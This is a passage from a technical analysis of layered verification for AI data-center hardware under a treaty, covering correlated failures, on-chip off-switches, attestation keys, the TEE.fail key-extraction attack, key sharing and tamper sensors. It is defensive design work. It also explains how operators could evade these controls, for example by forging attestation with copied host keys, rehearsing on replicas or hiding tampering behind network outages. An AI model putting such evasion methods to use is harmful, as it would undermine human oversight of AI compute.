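Q_A and Q_B are the layers' average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure rates against a particular attack. The covariance is positive if the attacks that get past A also tend to get past B, and negative if A is strong where B is weak. In the example with ordinary and skilled attackers, the product Q_A Q_B is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.0324, so the covariance adds about three times as much as the product to the chance that both layers fail.

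Designers can separate the layers by using different teams, power supplies and locations, but this can at best make the layers' failures independent. Forced diversity goes further by requiring different technologies or algorithms. In what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, the designer works out which attacks are most likely to get past one layer and makes the next layer especially strong against them.

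Tailoring can mean choosing a layer that looks worse on its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers take the server to a laboratory in half of all attempts and work inside the hall in the other half. The server enclosure misses 16 percent of the laboratory attempts and 4 percent of those in the hall, or 10 percent overall. The verifier has the budget for one more layer, either a second sensor mesh around the rack or cameras and removal records that the verifier controls.

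| Second layer | Misses laboratory attempts | Misses attempts in the hall | Misses on average | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mesh | 12% | 2% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Cameras and records | 2% | 20% | 11% | 0.56% |

The cameras fail more often on average than the second mesh, but adding them to the enclosure gives more protection because they tend to stop the attacks that the enclosure misses. The last column assumes that the two layers fail independently within each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit on the combined failure rate without this assumption. It is the failure rate of the better layer against each type of attack, averaged across the types. The limit is 3 percent for the enclosure and cameras, and 7 percent for the enclosure and second mesh. The second mesh alone also fails 7 percent of the time, so in the worst case the original enclosure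 adds no protection.

An operator who knows these figures won't divide its attempts evenly. It will attack the two meshes in the laboratory, where 1.9 percent of attempts escape both layers, and the enclosure and cameras inside the hall, where 0.8 percent escape both. The assessor should therefore judge each pair by its worst row, not its average. An average is useful only when the verifier has good reason to think the operator can't choose freely.

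### Copies and diversity on one chip

Identical copies of a defense can be very effective or nearly useless, depending on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system as an example. Attacking the premises of all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if they all run software with the same back door, an attacker who finds it can attack all 13 with hardly any more effort than attacking one.

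*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes copying on a much larger scale, with thousands of security blocks in a chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as routing data to the left or right. It keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid license, and falls with every operation. To get a license, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizing party, which returns a license valid only for that number. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip and the chip's results become useless.

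Computer security normally favors the attacker, who needs to find only one way in. The paper argues that chip locking can reverse this, because the attacker has to get around every block without damaging the chip. If an attacker could safely disable any one block 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of safely disabling 10,000 blocks would be about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation applies only when the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. Ten thousand identical blocks have the same circuit and check licenses the same way. If there is a 1 percent chance that the license check has an exploitable flaw, there is at least a 1 percent chance that all the blocks fail together, however many there are.

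The paper therefore suggests building several kinds of block into each chip. Some could use other signature algorithms, including ones that should withstand a quantum computer. Others could count their licenses instead of generating random numbers, since random number generators are hard to verify. A third kind would use no cryptography and would instead hold 10,000 secret bits that the authorizing party also knows. Each license would have to contain the 50 bits that the block selects. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, an attacker who had recorded them all would know about half the bits and would need around a year of guessing to forge a license.

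Every variant has weaknesses. The version without cryptography relies entirely on a stored secret, which an attacker could steal, whereas the main design stores only a public key. The counting version needs a high voltage to record each license, and several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies it, which introduces a new common cause of failure. These weaknesses are acceptable if an attacker has to defeat every variant, but they are a serious problem if any part of the chip depends on only one, because the attacker can then use that part by defeating that variant alone. The paper recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path through the chip, but the audit would also have to check that those blocks are of different kinds.

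Even a chip with perfectly diverse blocks comes from one factory and one set of design files. The paper proposes that auditors take apart and image a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Ansari calls the paper's design the most detailed so far for a hardware off-switch, but describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

### What the attacker has to pay

Links between layers also affect the cost of an attack. Each different method the attacker needs adds its own development cost:

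Total cost = development cost of each method + (cost per layer × number of layers × number of servers)

Suppose, using invented prices, that each method of defeating a layer costs $10 million to develop and $1,000 per layer to apply to a server. An attacker needs three methods to defeat three different layers, but one method may work on all three if they are copies.

| Servers attacked | Cost per server, three different layers | Cost per server, three copies |
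|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $33,000 | $13,000 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 100,000 | $3,300 | $3,100 |

Making the layers different adds $20 million to the attacker's costs, regardless of the number of servers. That could be enough to stop a criminal group that wants one copy of a model's weights. But across 100,000 servers it comes to only $200 each, so a large fleet's protection has to come from the work the attacker must repeat on every server.

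The main attacker considered in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. At the prices in the table, that would pay for defeating three different layers on more than 320,000 servers. For an attack on even 10,000 servers to exceed the budget, each layer would have to cost the attacker over $32,000 per server.

The $20 million is also the most that diversity can add at these prices, because it applies only if developing one method does not help with the next. An attacker that already has the laboratory and staff may develop the second and third methods for half the price, which would reduce the extra cost to $10 million.

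The defender has to pay for diversity too. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. AI tools have recently made program versions much cheaper, but new enclosures still need prototypes and physical testing. Three separate designs could be hard to justify for a treaty that covers a single hall of 1,000 servers.

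### Attackers who rehearse on replicas

Many security engineers distrust all such probabilities because attacks are deliberate, not random. An operator can buy the same servers, build copies of the enclosures and practice out of sight. It will try a method on the real hall only after it has worked many times on the replicas. This operator will therefore get through either almost every time or not at all, so knowing that the enclosure fails in 10 percent of tests is little help in predicting the outcome.

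Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty remains even when an attack is deliberate, because the attacker doesn't know everything about the system and the defender doesn't know what the attacker can do. The probability expresses how strongly someone should believe that an attack will succeed, given what they know. They compare the objection to an older one about software. Software fails every time it meets the same conditions, but nobody can predict its next failure. They concede that past data are almost no help in predicting a single attack by a hostile government. They think these probabilities are most useful for comparing designs and for exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism.

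The reply is sound, but the objection still changes the calculation. Much of the 10 percent now represents the chance that the operator has found a working method, and all the servers share that chance. If the chance that the operator has a method for all three layers is one in a thousand, the chance that it can alter one server is about the same, and the chance that it can alter all 1,000 is nearly as high. Lohn finds it encouraging that attackers tend to resemble each other, because a defense that stops one will probably stop the rest. That helps a defender who cares mainly about preventing the first breach, but similar attempts also tend to succeed together, which is a problem for a verifier who can tolerate a few altered servers but not hundreds.

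A covert operator that has rehearsed can still be caught, because it has to escape detection at every attempt. In the hall, altering more than 40 accelerators means opening at least 11 servers. The table shows the operator's chance of never being noticed, assuming that the risk of detection at each server is independent of the risk at the others.

| Chance of escaping notice at each server | 11 servers | 100 servers | 1,000 servers |
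|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An operator that wants the whole hall needs extraordinary reliability, but good preparation is enough for 11 servers. The claim about secret alteration requires a 90 percent chance of detection, so with 11 servers the operator's chance of escaping notice at each one must be no higher than 81 percent. An operator that has practiced for a year on exact replicas might well do better than that.

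The separate risks in the table come from differences between servers, such as a technician's slip or small variations in manufacturing. Other risks affect all the servers equally. If the manufacturer has revised the enclosure since the operator obtained its samples, the method may fail on the first real server, so the chance of detection from this risk is the same for 11 servers as for 1,000. A failure also reveals the attack only if it looks like tampering, so the operator can tolerate some failures if it can pass off ruined servers as ordinary breakdowns.

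Practice also shortens the time an attacker spends under observation. In a second model, Lohn assumes that defenders are equally likely to notice an attack at any moment during it. If noticing takes 30 days on average and each of three layers takes the attacker ten days, the attacker has a 37 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. If rehearsal reduces the work to one day per layer, the chance rises to 90 percent. The model applies to work done inside the hall, but not to work on a server that has been taken to the laboratory, where the verifier can't watch.

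A state acting openly can fail many times, because it can practice on the servers it has seized and loses only one with each failed attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of producing a working method, 22 attempts would give the state a 90 percent chance of finding one and use up about 2 percent of the hall's servers.

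## Keys that tie the layers together

A verifier abroad sees only signed messages from the data hall, so an operator who copies a layer's signing key can forge that layer's evidence without getting past the layer again. If the evidence for two layers depends on one key, copying that key lets the operator forge both, which is a common-cause failure. Shared keys are easier to find than most other causes of such failures, because a designer can list every key in the system and trace what depends on it.

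### Drawing the dependency graph

Suppose the hall's servers work much as current ones do, with an enclosure and cameras added. Each accelerator uses an identity key to sign reports about its own firmware and settings. The server's root of trust, a small security chip on the board, signs a record of the firmware that ran at startup. The host processor, the general-purpose chip that sends work to the accelerators, uses an attestation key to sign reports about the software it runs. The enclosure derives its PUF key from the intact wall. The verifier's recorder signs camera footage and door records with a log key. The manufacturers' root keys sit above all of these and sign certificates confirming that a particular chip's key is genuine.

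In this design the host also checks the reports from its accelerators and its enclosure, and sends the verifier one signed summary. The table lists what a thief could forge with a copy of each key.

| Copied key | What the thief can forge | Layers affected | Accelerators affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator identity key | One accelerator's reports | Package | 1 |
| Server root-of-trust key | The server's startup record | Server | 4 |
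| Host attestation key | Summaries covering software, accelerators and enclosure | Package and server | At least 4 |
| Enclosure key | Messages that the wall is intact | Server | 4 |
| Facility log key | Footage and door records | Facility | 4,000 |
| A manufacturer's root key | The identity of any chip of that make | Every layer that uses that make | All, in every hall |

A table like this summarizes a dependency graph. The top row of the graph has one claim per layer, for example that the accelerator is genuine, that the server is closed and runs approved software, and that no hardware has been added or removed without being recorded. Under each claim is the key whose signature supports it. Arrows run to each key from anything that could let someone copy it, replace it or obtain a false signature from it, including the key that certifies it, the chip that holds it, any software that can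 request a signature, and the physical boundary around the chip. Where several keys support one claim, the graph should show whether the claim fails when any of them is lost or only when all of them are.

The designer then crosses out one item at a time and follows the arrows upward. If removing an item invalidates claims in more than one layer, that item is a shared weakness. This is worth repeating for pairs of items, since ten items make only 45 pairs.

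Physical boundaries belong in the graph because a key is no safer than the place that holds it. In the hall, this creates a circular dependency. The host's attestation key is safe only while the enclosure keeps the operator away from the processor, yet the host uses that key to sign the message that the enclosure is closed. An operator who gets through the wall and copies the key can keep reporting that the enclosure is closed. To prevent this, the enclosure should sign its own messages with a key that is destroyed when the wall is damaged, and the verifier should check that signature directly.

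The facility layer can also depend on the server layer. If the verifier's recorder runs on an ordinary server with the same make of processor as the hosts, whatever exposes the hosts' keys may expose the log key too.

### The TEE.fail attack

An attack published in October 2025 showed how much can depend on the host's key. Intel and AMD server processors have built-in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which encrypt a program's memory and isolate the program from everything else on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls. Nvidia's confidential computing feature extends this protection to its GPUs. Intel does not consider a GPU a complete TEE on its own, because the processor's TEE supplies the measurements and attestations needed to trust the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's feature, explains that the protected virtual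 machine on the host has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe copying attestation keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. With such a key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They then ran GPU work without TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own. They didn't need to steal an Nvidia key, because once they had the host's key, the verifier had no reliable evidence that the GPU that signed the report was the one doing the work.

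The attack requires physical access to the server, and the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, so an assessor who relied on that figure would have greatly overestimated the cost of extracting a host key. The researchers also found that Intel's two TEE technologies, SGX and TDX, rely on a single signing component certified by Intel, so using both would not have given a verifier two independent sources of evidence.

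Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for their products. Intel restated this earlier position in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave it as the reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia had known of the findings since June 2025 and was reportedly preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

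These replies may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud company, but not a treaty verifier who suspects the operator. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a malicious operator can produce a valid attestation while secretly running the workload on hardware it can physically access. An assessor should therefore assume that the operator can copy a host's attestation key unless another layer keeps the operator away from the processor.

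Existing processors will not get a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the part of the processor responsible, and they expect such attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future. Intel's *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026), a technical paper revised in April, still lists only partial confidentiality against physical attacks. A vendor may still fix a flaw that is out of scope, however. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches released in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access, which AMD chose to provide as an extra precaution.

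Blocking physical access to a processor is also not enough to protect its keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. Proof that such a processor had been updated therefore did not show that its keys were safe.

### Chained, separate and combined keys

The host's signed summary starts a chain in which each layer checks the one below it and signs for it. In a full chain, the accelerator signs a report, the host checks it and signs for the server, and a gateway in the building checks all 1,000 servers and signs one statement for the hall. The verifier checks only the gateway's signature. This is simple and suits a data center that lets very little information out.

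The drawback is that the operator can introduce a false statement at any link. The operator can lie about one accelerator with that accelerator's key, about four with a host's key, and about all 4,000 with the gateway's key. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of copying each of the three keys in an accelerator's chain, the chance that it can forge a statement about that accelerator is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Each added layer increases this chance by giving the operator another key to copy.

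With separate keys, each layer sends the verifier its own signature, and the verifier checks each one against a different root. An attacker needs all three keys to forge a complete report, and with the same invented odds, the chance of getting them all falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This works only if the keys are separate at every level of the graph. Three signing keys held in the same host processor, or certified by the same root, protect no better than one key.

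The signatures must also concern the same hardware, which is where the GPU check failed in TEE.fail. A verifier can prevent that kind of substitution in three steps:

1. When the server is sealed, the verifier records which host, accelerators and enclosure belong together.
2. For each check, it sends a fresh random number, and every component includes that number in its signed report.
3. It accepts the reports only if all the signatures are valid and the identities match the record.

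Even then, an accelerator's signature is independent evidence only for what the accelerator can measure by itself, such as its firmware version or the number of operations it has performed. It cannot detect whether the lid above it is closed. If it relies on the host to identify the program it is running, that part of its report is no more reliable than the host.

With separate keys, the verifier can respond to one missing signature by sending an inspector while the server keeps running. But separate keys don't stop anyone from using the accelerators, so they offer no protection against someone who openly seizes the hardware.

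A combined key can tie the layers together. The verifier chooses a random key K that the accelerators need in order to run. It gives the package a random string R1 and the enclosure a random string R2, each as long as K, and gives a device in the building R3 = K ⊕ R1 ⊕ R2. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. At startup, the server collects all three strings and combines them with ⊕ to recover K. Any two of the strings reveal nothing about K.

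Damage to any layer now prevents servers from assembling the key, K. If someone cuts the enclosure wall, R2 is lost and the accelerators won't start. If a state expels the verifier, the device in the building can erase R3, and then no server can complete its next startup. Servers that are already running still hold K, so the design should make them reassemble it at short intervals.

Copying is a different matter, because the assembled key sits in one place. An attacker who can read it there has no need for the separate shares. If the operator has a 10 percent chance of breaching that place without triggering an erasure, and a 10 percent chance of copying each share elsewhere, its chance of obtaining K is

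0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

which is almost no better than the protection of a single layer. The equation is the common-cause formula again, with the place of assembly as the common cause. Assembling K in the host processor would make it vulnerable to another TEE.fail, so a designer would do better to assemble it inside the accelerator package, keep it there as briefly as possible, and use a different K for each server. For signatures, there are also methods that let the layers sign jointly without ever assembling the key. They don't help with a key that unlocks firmware, because the chip has to decrypt the firmware before it can run it.

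Giving every machine a full copy of a key, rather than a share of it, makes the key easier to steal. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network that kept one master key in the TEEs of all the computers that validate its transactions. They obtained the key from a single machine and used it to break the confidentiality of the whole network. If 1,000 servers hold the same key and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that having more operators run the same work makes errors easier to catch, but giving a secret to more operators creates more places where it can leak.

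### Requiring only some of the shares

Requiring every share makes the system fragile, since a false alarm or a failed part in any layer stops the server. In a threshold scheme, any k of the n shares are enough. A two-of-three scheme can be pictured as a straight line whose height at zero is the key, with each layer holding a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Higher thresholds use curves that take k points to determine. Real schemes use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that a share leaks no partial information about the key.

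If the operator copies each share with probability p, independently, its chance of collecting enough of them is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j shares out of n. The same formula gives the chance that enough shares are available to start the server. The table assumes that the operator copies each share with a probability of 10 percent and that each share is unavailable 1 percent of the time. It leaves out the risk at the place of assembly.

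| Shares required | Operator collects enough | Server can't start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (plain copies) | 27% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

In a hall of 1,000 servers, requiring all three shares would leave about 30 servers idle on average, compared with fewer than one when two are enough. If all three are required and a single device in the building supplies the third share to every server, the whole hall stops whenever that device is down, which is 1 percent of the time.

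Requiring only two of the three shares weakens protection more than the table shows, because damage to one layer no longer destroys the key. An operator could cut open the enclosure, lose R2, and still start the accelerators with the other two shares. A threshold therefore works better among spare components within a layer than across the layers. For example, three devices in the building could each hold part of the facility's share, and any two could supply it, while the server would still need a share from every layer.

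### Why a key for each device is not enough

Giving every processor its own key protects against class breaks only if the verifier checks which processor signed each report. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine processor, one copied key can sign reports for all 1,000 servers in the hall. That key can come from a processor that was never in the hall, so the operator doesn't have to get through any of the layers of protection there.

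A false report signed with a copied key looks exactly like a report from the processor that the key belongs to. The verifier can tell from the signature which key was used, but not whether someone else has a copy. If researchers publish a forged report and prove that a key has leaked from some processor of a given model, a verifier that can't tell which key leaked has to either reject every server with that processor model or keep accepting them all. TEE.fail created this problem on a large scale, since Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all commercially available server TEEs.

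The verifier can look for signs that a key is in use in two places. If every report contains a counter that only goes up, a copy and the original will eventually produce two different reports with the same number. But an operator who controls the network can disconnect the original and let the copy answer alone.

The more reliable remedy is a list of the processors the verifier accepts. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adopting such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version, in which the organization that manages a server signs a certificate containing the permanent identifier of its processor. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation and then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organization's certificate. A key stolen from an unlisted processor fails this comparison,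 because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

If processors are listed and each may report only on its own server, an operator needs the keys of at least 11 listed processors to lie about more than 40 accelerators through their hosts. Those keys are in servers inside the hall, so stealing them again requires getting past the enclosures.

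### Revocation, location and physical inventory

Intel has developed its own version of the list since the attack. Its Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements that a particular processor platform belongs to a named owner. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum post by the Intel moderator Benny_Intel, announced the first release of a tool that extracts the necessary identifiers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines the format. Intel now also offers software to sign and check the endorsements.

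The format has no direct way to revoke a single endorsement. An endorsement lasts five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short. They suggest grouping endorsements under intermediate certificates, so that revoking one certificate cancels a whole batch. Resetting a processor to its factory state also gives it a new identity, which makes its old endorsements useless. In Sakurai's scheme, the organization runs its own revocation list, because the manufacturer may take time to revoke a key.

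Revocation works only after someone has discovered the leak. A short validity period helps with undiscovered leaks if renewal requires fresh evidence. A 30-day endorsement that renews automatically protects no better than a five-year one. If the verifier renews a 30-day endorsement only after confirming that the seal is unbroken and the enclosure's own key still works, a thief who damaged either one loses access within a month.

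Both schemes have a more basic limitation in a treaty, because they assume that the organization signing the endorsements is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines. An operator under suspicion could endorse any processor, including one in a secret laboratory, so the verifier or a joint inspectorate must sign the endorsements instead. Intel's format would allow this, since the issuer of an endorsement does not have to own the hardware. The verifier would also decide when to revoke an endorsement.

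Other schemes add evidence of location. *Proof of Cloud* proposes matching the processor's attestation with a statement from a separate security chip, certified by the cloud provider, so that the verifier can confirm the machine is in the provider's data center. Sakurai objects that the separate chip adds vulnerabilities and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. For a treaty, the larger problem is again that the provider certifies the chip. A registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, comes closer to what rival states would need. According to Sakurai, its members witness machines in person and approve additions by majority vote, which he regards as costly.

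An entry on any of these lists shows where a processor was when someone registered it. The entry remains valid even if the operator later takes the processor to a laboratory. Inspectors can discover that a processor is missing by taking a physical inventory, in which they match each identity on the list to a chip in the hall. The table shows which copied host keys would still fool the verifier under each arrangement.

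| Source of the copied key | Any genuine processor accepted | Only listed processors accepted | List plus physical inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor that was never in the hall | Fools the verifier for any number of servers | Rejected | Rejected |
| Listed processor, since removed | Fools the verifier for any number of servers | Works for one server | Works until the next inventory |
| Listed processor still in place | Fools the verifier for any number of servers | Works for one server | Works for one server |
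| Manufacturer's root key | Fools the verifier for any number of servers | Works for every listed server | Works for every listed server |

The third row includes keys copied before the server was sealed. Elod raises this problem for secondhand processors in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum. A previous owner could have copied the keys months or years earlier, and locking up the processor afterwards doesn't help. The verifier should have the processor reset once it is inside the enclosure and list only the new identity.

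The last row is the hardest to fix. Someone with the root key can certify a new signing key under any identity on the list. The verifier could guard against this by recording each processor's public key as well as its identifier, so that a newly certified key would not match. Sakurai considered listing the keys but decided against it because they change with every security update. For a hall of 1,000 servers, each update would mean 1,000 new entries, all recorded carefully enough that the operator can't slip in a false one. That may be acceptable under a treaty, but hardly for a large cloud company.

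Recording public keys does not remove the manufacturer from the graph if it knows the secrets from which the chips derive their keys. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep these secrets and that a government could compel them to hand them over, but calls the argument speculative. The processor could instead generate a new key after the verifier has sealed the server, so that no earlier copy exists. The verifier would then rely on the chip's random number generator, which the same manufacturer designed.

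## Sensors, backup power and alarms across layers

An enclosure PUF can't recompute its key once the enclosure wall is damaged, but a running server already holds a copy of the key. Erasing that copy requires a sensor that responds to the break-in, power to run it, and a circuit that acts on the reading. Alarms in the other layers need the same three things, and if two layers share a sensor, power source or circuit, both can fail at once.

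### What each sensor can miss

| Sensor | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh (resistance) | Broken or bridged conductors in the wall | Entry where the mesh has gaps, such as cooling openings |
| Conductive mesh (capacitance) | Smaller electrical changes in the wall | Changes no larger than normal drift from heat and aging |
| Radio | Changes to the objects inside the case | Changes close to the walls or in places the waves barely reach |
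| Enclosure PUF | Damage to the wall, even with the power off | Attacks that leave the wall intact |
| Temperature and voltage sensors | Operation outside the normal range | An opening made under normal conditions |
| Lid switch | A lifted lid | Entry through any other surface |
| Camera | Movement of people and equipment | Anything inside a closed case or out of view |

Some of these sensors may be the same physical object. According to Petrie and Aarne, a designer can measure a mesh's resistance or its capacitance, or derive a PUF key from its electrical properties. A vendor whose product does all three might claim three sensors, but none of them would detect an opening that the mesh doesn't cover.

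Commercial products vary widely in their tamper protection. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) compare two devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard. Amazon's key-storage appliance, at Level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, at Level 4, combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. Meshes are hard to extend to a whole server and can't be resealed once opened, so the researchers tried radio instead.

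### A radio sensor in a working server

Two antennas inside the server's metal case measured how strongly signals passed between them at 500 frequencies. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a foreign object changes the result. At each frequency, the monitor compares the current signal strength, a, with the strength b that it recorded when the server was known to be intact:

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

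The value of d is 0 if the two strengths are equal, 0.2 if one is twice the other, and close to 1 if they are very different. The monitor averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

Fans and temperature changes also increase d. The researchers therefore took 300 measurements of the server in normal use and dropped the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Then, for ten days, a robot repeatedly inserted a needle one millimeter thick at 117 positions while the processors alternated between idling and full load. With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions. When transceivers costing under $5 replaced the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

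These counts leave out about 50 accessible positions, mostly in parts of the case that the waves barely reach. If the system had missed the needle at all of them, its detection rate would have been about two thirds. Staat and colleagues say such areas need extra antennas if they contain anything worth protecting.

Ten days is also too short to establish a false alarm rate. A server that runs for ten days without a false alarm could still have a true rate of up to about 110 a year, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01 a year, a manufacturer would need about 300 server-years without a false alarm, such as 1,000 servers running for nearly four months.

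The same sensor can miss most needle insertions when it uses a narrower radio band. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a thinner needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. With 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, the sensor detected the needle at every position, but so wide a band may conflict with radio regulations. With only 20 megahertz, it missed the needle at 77.2 percent of positions.

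The researchers' remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which the monitor can switch separately. Some settings reduced the miss rate in that narrow band to 36 percent. The panel also makes it harder for an operator to practice on a replica, because the correct reading depends on a setting the operator doesn't know.

### Parts that the sensors share

An alarm depends on a chain of parts. A controller reads the sensor, and its firmware checks whether the reading is abnormal. A circuit then erases a key or sends a message, which travels over a network to a person at an alarm desk. All the equipment needs power, and much of it needs a clock. These parts belong in the dependency graph along with the keys.

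The operator controls the mains supply, so active sensors need a battery. Staat and colleagues say a monitor must treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have tampered with the monitor while it was off. Two sensors on one battery both depend on it, so an enclosure PUF, which needs no battery, would complement the first sensor better than a second battery-powered one.

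Batteries also run down, and someone has to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest large batteries outside the protected boundary and small ones inside it. Removing the outer batteries would start a timer, and the inner ones would trigger the response if nobody restored the supply in time.

A single controller may read the mesh, the lid switch and the temperature sensor. An error in its firmware can disable all three, and a faulty update can do so in every server at once. Petrie and Aarne propose a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. This removes the central controller as a single point of failure, but if all the sensors run identical firmware, one error could still disable them all.

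**Clock.** The verifier uses timestamps to match a lid alarm with the camera footage. If both records use the same clock, they will still appear to agree when that clock is wrong. A slow clock also lengthens any grace period for changing a battery. O'Gara and colleagues want clocks that resist attempts to speed them up or slow them down, and suggest erasing keys if the sensors that calibrate the clock give abnormal readings.

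**Network and alarm desk.** A broken network can block every alarm in the hall. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier investigates when the signal stops. The signal should include a fresh random number, as the attestation reports do. A network outage would then look like 1,000 alarms at once, so the verifier needs a rule for handling outages in advance. If it just waits for the network to recover, the operator can use an outage to hide tampering.

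### Two layers in the nShield Connect

The nShield Connect, a network appliance made by the security company Entrust, stores cryptographic keys. It is a useful example because businesses already use it and its manual describes the compromises between security and maintenance. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, the certified FIPS 140-2 Level 3 boundary surrounds a module inside the appliance. The outer case adds a holographic seal, switches under the lid, and baffles that keep objects out of the vents. If the appliance detects tampering with the case, it stops all cryptographic work, alerts the operator and has to be reset to its factory state.

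The two layers use different technologies, which helps make them independent. Entrust's later manual describes one of the company's inner cards, the Solo XC, which is coated in epoxy and responds to abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery or a failed sensor. A flaw in the lid switches would not affect these protections. Responding to a failed sensor is also good practice, because an attacker then gains nothing by breaking one.

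If the card loses its battery, it erases its unprotected secrets only when mains power returns, and if its security processor doesn't start, it never erases them. According to the manual, customers should watch for a particular pattern of flashes and destroy the card if it doesn't appear. Under a treaty, the verifier would have to watch for the flashes, since the operator might prefer to keep the card.

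The backup batteries for the case's tamper detection are on the fan tray, which is outside the security boundary so that technicians can replace worn-out fans without setting off an alarm. The batteries last at least three years without mains power. If the mains is off, a technician who removes the tray has one hour to install another before the appliance registers a tamper event. There is no time limit if the appliance is on standby power.

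Removing the batteries therefore triggers an alarm instead of preventing one, provided that the reserve and its timer work. But the batteries are in the replaceable fan tray, so each fan repair also removes the backup power for the case's tamper detection. An AI server with the same layout would need a verifier's camera on the fan tray, or at least a record of when each tray was removed.

The operator can also turn off the case's tamper detection from a menu on the front panel. This resets the appliance to its factory state, so a thief who does it is left with no usable keys. Restoring the keys requires a quorum of administrator cards (a minimum number from a set). An operator with enough cards can therefore restore them and keep using the appliance with only the inner layer protected.

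That is acceptable for a company protecting its own keys, although Entrust's later manual advises against disabling the case's detection, which it calls a critical part of its defense in depth. Under a treaty, the verifier should hold enough cards to prevent the operator from reaching a quorum alone. If restoring the keys takes three of five cards and the verifier holds three, the operator can switch off the outer layer but can't run the appliance afterwards without the verifier's consent.

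In the earlier of the two manuals, the tamper circuit's clock is synchronized with the appliance's system time. In the later one, it runs independently, so times in the tamper log may differ slightly from those in other logs. The independent clock is still better for a verifier, because changing the system time doesn't change the tamper record. Entrust says the appliance never erases its logged tamper events.

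### Cross-triggering

In the nShield Connect, an alarm from the case stops the whole appliance. O'Gara and colleagues recommend more generally that defenses cross-check each other, with each layer monitoring whether the others are working, and cross-trigger each other, so that an alarm in one layer sets off the response in another. In the hall, opening a server's enclosure could make the four packages inside erase their keys before anyone has touched a package.

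With cross-triggering, an attacker loses more when an attack fails. If an operator sets off the enclosure alarm in a laboratory, the four packages inside lose their keys too, instead of staying intact for the operator to work on. O'Gara and colleagues add that cross-triggering hampers the attacker's research, because the attacker can't divide the system into independent parts to study separately.

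The connection between the layers needs protection as well. If the enclosure sends a message only when it detects tampering, an attacker can prevent the cross-trigger by cutting the connection. The packages could instead require a signed "closed" message every second and erase their keys if the messages stop. Cutting the connection would then erase the keys, but a loose connector would also erase them.

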